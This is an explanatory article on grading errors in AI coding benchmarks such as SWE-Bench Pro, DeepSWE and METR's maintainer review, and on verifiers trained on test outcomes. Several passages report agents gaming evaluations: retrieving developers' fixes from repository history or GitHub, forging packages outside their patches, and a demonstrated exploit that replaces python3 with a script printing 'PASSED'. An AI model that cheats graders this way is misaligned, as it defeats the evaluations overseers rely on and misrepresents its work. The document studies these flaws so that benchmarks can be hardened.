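In May 2026, a startup called Datacurve released a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, along with an audit of how accurately it and SWE-Bench Pro grade patches. (Together AI has described an unrelated 2025 coding agent with the same name.) Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten configurations of frontier models three times on every task. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that, by the model's verdicts, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%.

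The false-pass figure (8.5%) and the false-fail figure (24%) are both shares of all runs, although this wording suggests that the first is a share of wrong patches and the second a share of correct ones. If that were so, the overall share of misgraded runs would have to lie between 8.5% and 24%. VentureBeat gives it as 32%, which is the sum of the two figures, allowing for rounding.

The tests are then less accurate than they first appear. If half of the runs passed, 17% of those passes would be false (8.5 out of 50). Correct patches would make up 65.5% of all runs, and the tests would have rejected 37% of them. Regardless of the actual pass rate, the solve rate on this sample was 15.5 points too low, because false fails outnumbered false passes by that much.

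The percentages are less precise than they would be if the roughly 900 runs on each benchmark were independent, because the same tests grade all 30 runs on a task. About 216 runs on SWE-Bench Pro were false fails, and as few as eight tasks with unfair tests could have produced all of them. A different sample of 30 tasks might have given quite a different result.

The audit also relied on one language model as its judge, with no human reviewers. If the judge wrongly disagreed with the tests, Datacurve counted a test error, and if both missed the same fault, it counted a correct grade. Datacurve had a commercial interest in the outcome because it used the audit to introduce its own product. It did publish the agents' runs, so others could check them later.

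Yao and colleagues looked for violated requirements in 751 passing patches on SWE-Bench Pro and confirmed each violation with a test. They rejected 219 of the patches (29.2%), which is 15% of all the runs in their sample, compared with 8.5% in Datacurve's audit. The two audits covered different models, but Datacurve's judge, which did not use that kind of testing, may well have missed some faults. Yao and colleagues audited only passing patches, so their work gives no second estimate of the false fails.

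Datacurve also found that agents could look up the developers' fix, because SWE-Bench Pro's containers, the isolated environments in which agents work, included the repository's full history. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each retrieved the fix in more than 12% of the reviewed runs. Those runs made up about a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never retrieved it. Like the answers leaked in SWE-bench's issue texts, copied fixes inflate the solve rate but usually aren't false passes.

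### OpenAI's second audit

OpenAI's audit, two months later, counted faulty tasks instead of misgraded runs. An automated filter read each task's instructions, its tests and the models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, several AI agents that could run the tests and read the surrounding code independently investigated each task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarizes the share of broken tasks as about 30%.

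OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. It had already found two of them in its audit of Verified: overly specific tests, and prompts that leave out a requirement the tests enforce. The other two are *misleading prompts*, which point the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject, and *low-coverage tests*, which check so little that an incomplete patch can pass.

All of these except low-coverage tests cause false fails. OpenAI's example of a contradiction between prompt and tests comes from a task about tables of contents. The agent has to write a method that turns each entry into a line of text, with vertical bars between the fields. The prompt specifies the exact spacing, and its example for "Chapter 1" on page 1 starts with one space before the first bar, but the hidden test requires two. For an entry two levels down, the prompt shows two asterisks, one space and a bar, and the test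 again requires two spaces, so an agent that follows the prompt exactly fails.

The extra space probably comes from an empty field. If the developers' code puts a space on each side of an optional label, an entry without a label ends up with two spaces in a row. Whoever wrote the prompt may have lost one of them in copying. More detailed instructions were supposed to prevent false fails, but each added detail can also contradict a test.

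The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which cause false passes. The agent-assisted review found them in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks. They were the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4%, or about 69 tasks. OpenAI published no such percentages for the other three types of fault. Reviewers tend to notice an overly specific test when it fails a sensible patch, but to spot a low-coverage test they have to think of a mistake it would let through. Both figures may well be too low, because nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks more closely. As with Verified, they are also shares of tasks, so they can't be compared with Datacurve's 8.5%, which is a share of runs.

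As on Verified, a strong model can pass many of the broken tasks. Claude Fable 5's score of 80.3% corresponds to 587 solved tasks, but the engineers' count leaves at most 482 sound ones, so it must have passed at least 105 tasks they judged broken. Weak tests would make some of these easier to pass.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation less than six months later. It called for experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models, instead of adapting issues and tests written for human collaborators.

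### SWE-Bench Pro V2

Scale AI chose to repair the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) describes several rounds of work, the last of which began with two audits.

For the *artifact audit*, a language model compared each task's instructions with its tests and gold patch, without running anything. It checked for requirements that appeared only in the tests, contradictions, leaked answers and untested changes. After a human auditor reviewed the results, 161 tasks remained flagged.

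For the *failure audit*, the team ran four agent configurations on every task, using Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Another model read each failed run and judged whether the agent or the task was at fault. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the artifact audit had missed. One flagged task came from vuls, a security scanner that lists the applications on a computer. When an application's name was unreadable, patches from two configurations reported its folder name, `Sample.app`, as the instructions required. The test expected `Sample`, because the gold patch removes the `.app` ending.

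Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flags and revising tasks. When a test checked something the instructions omitted, they added it to the instructions and left the test unchanged. A revision went ahead only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, wrote a passing solution from the revised text alone. This is good evidence that the new instructions are sufficient, but it doesn't show whether the tests would catch a bad patch.

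Across the whole process, the team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, for a total of 480 out of 731:

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Grading script or container is faulty | 228 | 19 |
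| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 repaired or removed tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but not all of them were broken in OpenAI's sense. Just over half (247) were repaired or removed because of the grading machinery, and many of those repairs only narrowed a script that had been running a whole repository's tests. Excluding these 247 and the tasks in the miscellaneous row leaves 212, or 29% of the benchmark, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

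The fourth row shows what the repair left undone. The engineers wrote no new tests, so they had to discard nearly every task whose tests they found inadequate. In one such task, from the flipt project, the agent had to add a cache, which stores results for reuse. The tests covered only what happens when the cache produces an error, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would pass. Only one of the tasks kept in V2 gained any test assertions. Yu and colleagues had strengthened the tests for 97 of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, which suggests that 34 inadequate test suites out of 731 is a considerable undercount.

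### What the hardened grader prevents

Dan and colleagues also rebuilt the grading process for every task. The old grader ran the tests in the same container the agent had used, so an agent could replace the `python3` program with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks without changing any source code. Dan and colleagues demonstrated this with a scripted agent, but real agents running Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling did something related. When they could not download a software package, they sometimes forged one outside their patch. The new grader extracts the patch, applies it to a fresh container and runs the tests there, so the forged packages are missing and the patch fails.

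Sharing a container also caused false fails. An agent sometimes correctly updated a data file that the grader also had to change when adding the hidden tests. The two edits conflicted, so the grader could not install the tests and the agent scored zero. This happened in 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. The new grader restores such files before it adds the tests.

While the agent works, the container can now connect only to the model, and its copy of the repository no longer contains the fix. In an earlier round, a frontier model had copied the developers' solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. It could evidently do about two thirds of them without copying, much as AutoCodeRover could still solve most of its leaked tasks after Aleithan deleted the hints.

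### Why the scores rose to 99%

Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%). The weakest of the eleven systems tested, Claude Haiku 5.5, solves 87.2%. Dan and colleagues also selected 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

These scores are far above the 80.3% on the old version, but the models are newer and no published table compares the same models on both versions, so the size of the repair's effect is unknown. Individual tasks show some of the effect. In a group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been solved by any configuration on the old version, and 15 are now solved by every frontier system. For example, all five systems the team compared solved the vuls task once its instructions mentioned removing `.app`.

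The team's method of finding faults would also have raised scores. The failure audit examined tasks that Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 had failed, and nobody gave their passes the same scrutiny. The team was therefore likely to repair or remove a task if its tests wrongly rejected Opus 5's patch, but to keep it if they wrongly accepted the patch. The engineers' checks limit the damage from mistaken flags but can't correct for passes that nobody examined.

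Opus 5 scores 99.4%, so almost none of its patches can be false fails, and nearly all of the remaining grading errors must be false passes. Dan and colleagues confirmed that the gold patch passes every task and an empty patch fails every task, but a weak test can meet both conditions, as the flipt tests presumably did.

### DeepSWE: fitting the tests to the task

SWE-Bench Pro starts with existing tests and adjusts the task text to fit them. DeepSWE's creators instead commissioned 113 new tasks across 91 open-source repositories and had tests written for each. As Epoch AI notes, nobody has merged the solutions into the projects, so a model is less likely to have seen them. The reference solutions average 668 added lines, several times more than in SWE-Bench Pro, yet the prompts are less than half as long as SWE-Bench Pro's.

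The prompts can be short because, according to Datacurve, the tests check only the behaviour that the prompt describes and accept any internal names or structure. On SWE-Bench Pro, one agent had failed because the tests imported a private helper function from the gold patch, while the agent had put that logic directly where it was needed. A DeepSWE test would call the feature as a user of the software does and check the result, so either arrangement would pass.

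This should greatly reduce false fails, and Datacurve's 1.1% suggests that it does, but some remain. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran every reference solution through its own tests, and four of the 113 failed even when rerun alone. Kim could not tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests were unreliable or some software they relied on had changed. In June, Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) fixed problems caused by such software changes, removed unreliable tests and moved grading to a clean container. Scores for the ten configurations Datacurve compared changed by −3.8 to +9.1 points, and the order at the top stayed the same.

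False passes are the larger problem. For *Veritas*, a project on generating tests automatically, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) removed one block of changes from each reference solution and reran the tests. The tests accepted the incomplete solution on 36 of 106 tasks, not counting seven whose reference solutions were failing or unstable. This shows that the tests leave parts of many solutions unchecked, although some of the removed blocks may not have mattered, so the 36 incomplete solutions weren't necessarily all wrong.

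Yao and colleagues used agent runs that Datacurve had published, and rejected 1,240 of 2,848 passing patches (43.5%). In one of their examples, the agent's code fails when an array is assigned to itself in reverse order. If *a* is [1, 2, 3], then `a[::-1] = a` should change it to [3, 2, 1], but the code overwrites the array while still reading from it and produces [1, 2, 1]. The official tests always assign from a separate array, so they never expose the mistake.

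In another case, the test required one compressed snapshot of a program to be smaller than another. If the snapshot was too large, the agent's code cut bytes off the end until it was small enough, which corrupted the data. The test checked behaviour rather than structure, but it compared only the lengths and never decompressed the result, so it could not detect the corruption.

The 1,240 patches are about 20% of all the runs Yao and colleagues considered, compared with the 0.3% that Datacurve's judge reported. That gap is too large to be due to chance. Yao and colleagues reject a patch if it violates even one requirement, and a long task has many. A patch with a 97% chance of meeting each of 20 independent requirements has a 54% chance of meeting them all. Datacurve's judge may have accepted patches that solved the main problem but failed in a minor case, or it may have missed the faults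 because it didn't run new tests.

The 43.5% is also uncertain because it depends on how the prompts are interpreted. Yao and colleagues also tried a method that takes less work, in which a test written to expose one patch's fault is run on every other patch for the same task. This method rejected 1,822 of the DeepSWE passes, but the full audit had rejected only about half of those. They attribute most of the disagreement to prompts that leave some behaviour ambiguous. Short prompts avoid dictating an implementation, but they leave more room to dispute what counts as correct.

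DeepSWE's tests may still be better at catching wrong patches than those of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro (V2). Rajan later found wrong patches that passed the tests on 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks, compared with 23 of 100 V2 tasks.

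## METR's maintainer review: patches that pass the tests and would not be merged

These audits used new tests or AI judges to assess whether a patch is correct. Maintainers deciding whether to merge a patch also consider its style and documentation. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis.

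An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then read 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Eleven had failed the tests. Of the four that had passed, only one lacked core functionality. But all four included too few tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, compared with 1.3 hours for a maintainer to do the average task from scratch.

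Four passing patches are too few to estimate a rate, and the reviewers did not maintain either project. In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which maintainers reviewed the patches.

### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

Two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx and one of pytest reviewed patches for METR. Their projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open, so that the maintainers could review it on GitHub as usual. They either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave a main reason for the request. They also estimated how far each patch had got towards being mergeable.

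The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches, and METR did not tell them which patches people had written. They often saw several patches for the same issue, which could have made them harsher over time, but their decisions showed no such pattern.

The review differed from normal practice in two ways. Most projects use *continuous integration*, which automatically runs the tests and formatting checks on every pull request. It couldn't run on the old copies, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any.

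The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI models. METR's counts for the five models add up to 265 patches that passed the hidden tests, and the maintainers also reviewed 31 that failed, to check for false fails. Some summaries, such as AttractivePenguin's *SWE-bench Scores Are Lying to You*, are therefore probably wrong to say that all 296 passed. METR's main results leave out the reviews of the 31 failing patches. An appendix gives the number of passing patches as 329, which doesn't fit these counts even if it includes the gold patches.

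### Maintainers who reject the developers' own fixes

The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 gold patches (68%), although their projects had merged all of them. Most of the rejected patches were close to mergeable, since the maintainers judged the average gold patch to be 90% of the way there. A model whose patches were as good as the developers' would have scored only 68% at that acceptance rate.

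METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. The test-based solve rate needs no adjustment because every gold patch passes the tests.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the solve rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply roughly these averages:

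| | Share of all tasks | Share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the hidden tests | 58% | 100% |
| Maintainer would merge it | 23% | 40% |
| Maintainer would merge it, adjusted | 34% | 58% |

METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even after the adjustment. The Decoder turned this into a headline, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. By these averages, the maintainers rejected about 60% of the passing patches, or 42% after the adjustment, so "half" is a fair round number between the two. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) gives a range of half to two thirds, depending on the model, which matches the unadjusted figures.

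The adjustment is imprecise because it depends on only 47 patches. The 68% baseline has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points, which METR's standard error doesn't include. A baseline of 55% would shrink the adjusted gap to about 16 points, and one of 81% would widen it to about 30. The maintainers may also have recognised some gold patches as code already in their projects and judged them more leniently. In that case, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

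METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to mergeable. The unadjusted gap was then 23.8 points, so about two in five passing patches failed to meet even this standard.

### Functional faults and matters of style

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch. *Core functionality* meant the patch did not properly resolve the issue or had bugs. *Breaks other code* meant it damaged something else in the project. If the maintainer is right, a patch rejected for either of these reasons is incorrect, and its test result was a false pass. *Code quality* covered wordy code, poor style and departures from the project's conventions, none of which makes a patch incorrect.

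METR describes in words how the reasons varied between models, without giving percentages in the text:

| Model | Passing patches | How its results compared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Far more patches accepted than for 3.5 Sonnet, but also more rejected for core functionality |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Few more accepted than for 3.7 Sonnet, but many failed only on code quality instead of failing the tests |
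| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than the Claude models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mainly better code quality than Opus 4 |

The accompanying chart shows the categories for each model. In the Hacker News discussion *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged* (mustaphah, 2026), a reader called kqr estimated from the chart that "a quarter or so" of the passing patches do not solve the problem. This is one person's rough reading for all five models together. If it is right, well under half of the rejections were for core functionality, and the headline figure is about twice the share of patches that did not solve the problem.

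A quarter is well above the 11% that Wang and colleagues estimated with PatchDiff, though they counted every undecided patch as correct. The maintainers may also have made mistakes, because they had to judge the code without running the tests. They rejected about a third of the gold patches, and if any of those rejections were for core functionality, some of the complaints about agents' patches are probably mistaken too.

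Maintainers seem to have rarely rejected patches for breaking other code. Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul told LeadDev that this suggests that patches work for the project if they pass the grader. However, reviewers can't easily tell from reading a patch that it breaks something in a distant file. When Wang and colleagues ran the test files that the benchmark skips, 7.8% of the passing patches failed at least one. Maintainers without continuous integration could easily have missed such faults.

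Ritter also attributes many of the code-quality rejections to the maintainers' personal opinions. The rejected gold patches partly support this, since other reviewers had merged them. But opinion alone doesn't explain why the same maintainers accepted 68% of the gold patches and only about 40% of the agents' passing patches.

### Weak evidence that the gap is growing

Solve rates rose faster than adjusted merge rates, by 9.6 percentage points a year. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. Leaving out GPT-5, the only model that didn't set a new high on release, reduces the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On the scikit-learn tasks, merge rates rose faster than solve rates. METR therefore describes its evidence that solve rates rose faster as weak.

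Even if the difference is real, passing patches were not necessarily getting worse. If maintainers always merged 40% of passing patches, a 10-point rise in the solve rate would raise the merge rate by only 4 points, widening the gap by 6. The trends with and without the adjustment imply that solve rates rose by about 28 points a year and unadjusted merge rates by about 12. Relative to their averages of 58% and 23%, both grew at about the same pace, so there is little sign that newer models' passing patches were less likely to be merged.

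Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* concludes from the same merge rates that language models had not improved at programming for more than a year. It predicts each model's merge rate from those of the other models, and assuming a constant rate gave smaller errors than assuming a steady rise (0.0100 against 0.0129). Five data points can't support this conclusion. Each slope is estimated from only four noisy values, so a constant can easily predict better than a rising line even when the true rate is rising.

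METR also converted the results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing successfully. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes based on test results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The ratio between the two is uncertain because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, but the horizon based on maintainers' decisions was shorter for every model.

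### Would a second attempt close the gap?

The agents submitted each patch once and received no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The case for better prompting is more convincing for style than for functional faults, because a developer can tell an agent in advance to follow the project's conventions, but somebody has to notice a bug before asking for a fix.

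The lack of continuous integration probably caused some rejections, because contributors can normally use it to catch and fix formatting errors before a maintainer sees the patch. But the maintainers also overlooked missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual, and they may have trusted the patches more after hearing that the patches had passed a grader.

Individual reviewers also affect the results a great deal because there were only four maintainers. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points on scikit-learn, 23.3 on Sphinx and 43.1 on pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so that gap may reflect a strict reviewer as much as the project itself.

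To calculate merge rates over all tasks, METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the hidden tests. In the check of 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue. But the sample wasn't random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of almost one in five. OpenAI's audit had also just found many tests that reject correct patches. More false fails would narrow the gap only slightly. If maintainers would have merged a tenth of the failing patches, the unadjusted merge rate would rise from 23% to about 27%. The share of passing patches that they rejected doesn't depend on the failing ones.

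All five models are now more than a year old, and METR accepts that newer ones might do better. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, argued that even a tenfold gap would close quickly if AI capabilities keep doubling every three to six months.

### Merged patches can also be wrong

Maintainers sometimes merge patches that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code. Nine of the 30 fixes that maintainers had merged brought no significant speed-up on the main workload or made it slower. Nearly half of the merged fixes also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. Reviewers have to run the code to find out whether it is faster, though they can judge its style by reading.

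Maintainers reject some correct patches and accept some faulty ones, so their merge decisions are not simply a stricter version of the hidden tests. Like the tests, they are an imperfect measure of correctness.

### SWE-Gate: turning reviewers' comments into tests

Having maintainers read patches is slow, and each new agent needs a new review. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, the company had more than 20 maintainers write down what counts as mergeable in their own projects. The resulting benchmark grades patches with tests and a list of weighted criteria. A patch that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The score combines correctness with quality, so it doesn't show how many patches are wrong.

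*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a functional test for the reported bug and a separate constraint test for a requirement taken from a code review. In one task, the data-analysis library pandas silently accepts a type of data that it can't save in a certain file format. A patch must raise an explicit error to resolve the issue, and the error message must name the unsupported type to meet the constraint. A patch that raises an error without naming the type passes the functional test but fails the constraint test.

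He and colleagues built the tasks as follows:

1. A language model extracts requests from reviewers' comments on merged pull requests. Filters remove those about formatting, naming or documentation, and those too vague to test.
2. The model keeps a request only if a patch could plausibly fix the bug and still violate it.
3. An agent finds a suitable place in another repository, introduces a similar bug there and writes the functional test.
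4. The agent writes the constraint test and two fixes, one that violates the constraint and one that satisfies it.
5. A program checks that each version of the code gives the results below. Another language model and then human reviewers remove unrealistic tasks.

| Version of the code | Functional test | Constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bug was added | Pass | – |
| With the bug | Fail | – |
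| Fix that violates the constraint | Pass | Fail |
| Fix that satisfies it | Pass | Pass |

This produced 303 tasks in 75 repositories. Four models attempted each task once, with the constraint written out in plain language:

| Model | Passed functional tests | Also passed constraint tests | Share violating the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 160 | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 120 | 35.8% |
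| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 130 | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 13 | 53.6% |
| Total | 644 | 423 | 34.3% |

The agents had been told about the constraints, so if the constraint tests are right, the other 221 patches did not do everything the task required. Some of the tests may be too strict, though. The checks in step 5 show that one compliant fix passes, but a compliant fix written differently might fail.

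He and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which a natural fix can pass the functional test and still violate the constraint. Their 34.3% figure shows how often agents make this mistake despite a written warning. It does not estimate the false-pass share on ordinary issues, many of which have no such trap.

The models also attempted the tasks without seeing the constraints, and 346 (49%) of the 706 patches that passed the functional tests violated the constraint. The similarity to METR's "half" is a coincidence. Many of the 346 may be correct, because an agent that has to raise an error, for example, cannot know that a reviewer elsewhere wanted the message to name the data type. A benchmark test that enforced this unstated requirement would be overly specific.

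Other constraints don't need to be stated because they follow from how the code already behaves. In a pull request for Pydantic, a data validation library, a contributor added a feature by changing a public interface. The reviewer objected that this would break other people's code and suggested adding a new parameter instead. The objection identified an error in the patch, even though the new feature worked.

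Stating the constraints reduced the share of violations from 49% to 34%, but the number of patches that passed the functional tests also fell, from 706 to 644. He and colleagues suggest that the extra requirement may lead agents away from simpler fixes that work. With one attempt per task, some of the drop could also be chance. The three stronger models did particularly badly on constraints that required a fix to cover more than the reported case, satisfying them in only 46% to 63% of their patches that passed the functional tests.

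## Verifiers trained to predict test outcomes: what they learn from false passes

Benchmark tasks have hidden tests because somebody has already fixed the bugs. A new issue has none, so a developer who asks an agent for ten patches needs another way to pick one. Since late 2024, researchers have been training models called learned verifiers to do this. A learned verifier reads the issue and the agent's work, runs no tests, and outputs a score for how likely the patch is to be correct. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on predicting an agent's reward early, presents such models as one way to address the errors in hidden tests. But verifiers learn from examples labelled correct or incorrect, and those labels usually come from running hidden tests.

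### Where the labels come from

SWE-Gym is a collection of 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories, built much like SWE-bench but meant for training. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran agents on these tasks and saved each *trajectory*, the full record of what an agent did and saw. They counted a trajectory as successful if the agent's patch passed the task's tests. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter language model on 1,318 passing and 1,318 failing trajectories to answer YES for the passing ones and NO for the failing ones. The model's score for a new trajectory is the probability it gives to YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

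The verifier's score helps choose among an agent's patches. The agent made 16 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, and at least one passed on 42.8% of the tasks. Submitting the attempt with the highest score solved 32.0%, compared with 20.6% for a single attempt.

Before accepting a task into SWE-Gym, the team checked that the gold patch passed more tests than the old code did. A task with weak tests can also meet that condition.

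*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model the same way on 5,700 trajectories, half of them passing. Its tasks come from individual commits, the recorded changes in a repository's history. When a commit had no suitable tests, a language model was given the developers' fix and wrote some. A YES label can therefore mean that a patch passed tests written by a language model.

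*SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write an analysis before answering YES or NO. In the first stage, GPT-5.5 compared a passing and a failing trajectory for the same issue and explained why one succeeded and the other failed. The model learned to imitate these explanations on 10,390 trajectories. If the passing patch in a pair was a false pass, GPT-5.5 may well have explained why a wrong patch was right.

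The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For each of about 109,000 further trajectories, the reward was +1 if the model answered YES and the unit tests had passed, or NO and they had failed. Any other answer received −1. Because the reward depended on the test results, which Hu and Chong call the ground truth, a model that correctly answered NO to a false pass received −1.

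Accuracy on 43,445 held-out trajectories rose from 57% before training to 66% after the first stage and 78% after the second. Because 66% of those trajectories had passed their tests, a model that always answered YES would also have scored 66%, 12 points below the final accuracy. After the second stage, the model correctly classifies 85% of the passing trajectories and 64% of the failing ones.

*SWE-RM* (2025) trains another verifier by applying the SWE-Gym recipe to trajectories from four task collections, including SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym. *Dockerless* (2026), which proposes a verifier that can explore the repository, calls the SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym models "execution-trained classifiers". These models learned about correctness only from test results, but they run no tests when they score a patch.

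### What a verifier fitted to test results estimates

A verifier that learned its labels perfectly would output the probability that a patch passes. The formula for the solve rate also works for a single patch, with *a* again standing for the false-pass rate and *b* for the false-fail rate:

P(pass | patch) = P(correct | patch)(1 − b) + P(wrong | patch)a

If *q* is the probability that the patch is correct given the verifier's input, the right-hand side becomes a + (1 − a − b)*q*.

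With *a* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.10, a certainly wrong patch scores 0.25 and a certainly correct one 0.90. The scores are poor estimates of the chance that a patch is correct. A patch that scores 0.5 has only a 38% chance of being correct, so a verifier that answers YES above 0.5 will approve some patches that are more likely wrong than right. But as long as *a* and *b* are the same for every patch and add up to less than 1, a patch that is more likely to be correct always gets a higher score, so a developer can still use the scores to pick the best of ten patches.

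In practice *a* differs between kinds of patch. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which presents a way to screen training tasks, describes several wrong patches that a competent programmer might write from the issue alone, such as a partial fix that covers the reported case but not the general one. Developers often build their tests around the reported case, so a partial fix is much more likely to pass than a patch based on a wrong idea of the bug. Here are two invented patches for the same issue:

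| | General fix | Fix for the reported case only |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is correct (*q*) | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of passing if wrong (*a*) | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of failing if correct (*b*) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of passing | 66% | 82% |

A perfect predictor of test results ranks the second patch higher, even though that patch is much less likely to be correct. False fails can also distort the ranking. If many training tasks have tests that require the developers' own function names or message wording, a verifier may learn to give higher scores to patches that look like the project's usual code and lower scores to correct patches with an unusual design.

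More training data would not necessarily help. Random labelling errors tend to average out, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that a wrong program that passes a weak test passes it every time. If partial fixes pass on many tasks, more examples only strengthen the verifier's bias toward them. If the false passes have little in common, a verifier without access to the tests has no pattern to learn, and its ranking of patches should be mostly unaffected. The wrong patches confirmed by hand in the PatchDiff study were varied, and only about a quarter were partial fixes.

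A verifier could also learn to rely on the agent's own claims of success, as an experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests. When they trained a version on only the final patch, without the rest of the trajectory, the solve rate from picking one of 26 attempts fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. When the full version wrongly answered YES to one failing trajectory, the passages that carried the most weight were those in which the agent said that its fix worked and that it had handled the edge cases.

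An agent with a partial fix often reports success in good faith too. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that misses this condition may fix the function for ordinary lists, write a test with an ordinary list, see it pass and conclude that it has finished. If the developers' tests also omit the empty list, the trajectory is labelled YES, and the verifier gets another training example that pairs a confident report with a patch labelled correct. Reading the trajectory did help Jain and colleagues' verifier pick more patches that pass the hidden tests, but those tests alone can't show whether the additional patches were correct.

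### Picking one patch out of many

Suppose an agent writes ten patches for an issue, five pass the hidden tests, and four of those five are correct. A verifier that predicts test results perfectly gives all five the same top score. Choosing among them at random gives an incorrect patch a fifth of the time, and the benchmark still records the task as solved. If the agent writes 100 patches and the proportions stay the same, the chance of choosing an incorrect one is still a fifth.

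Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), using real tests instead of a learned verifier. They had models write programs for HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short exercises, accepted any program that passed the original tests, and then checked the accepted programs with the much larger EvalPlus tests. Writing more programs can raise the chance that one passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. The share of passing programs that are correct therefore limits a model's accuracy, however many attempts it gets. This limit was lower for weaker models, and some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

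Over a whole benchmark, extra attempts can even raise the share of wrong programs among those accepted. Easy tasks get a passing program within a few tries, so most of the later tries go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Take 50 easy and 50 hard tasks. On an easy task, each attempt has a 76% chance of being correct and passing, and a 4% chance of being wrong and passing. On a hard task, the chances are 2% and 3%. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, the expected results are:

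| | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task | 39 | 3.5 |
| Unlimited attempts | 67.5 | 32.5 |

If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, unlimited attempts bring no benefit, since the balance is 35.5 in the first row and 35 in the second. Stroebl and colleagues measured this trade-off on HumanEval. When they assumed that a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. With more attempts, the share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and much more slowly for the Code Llama models.

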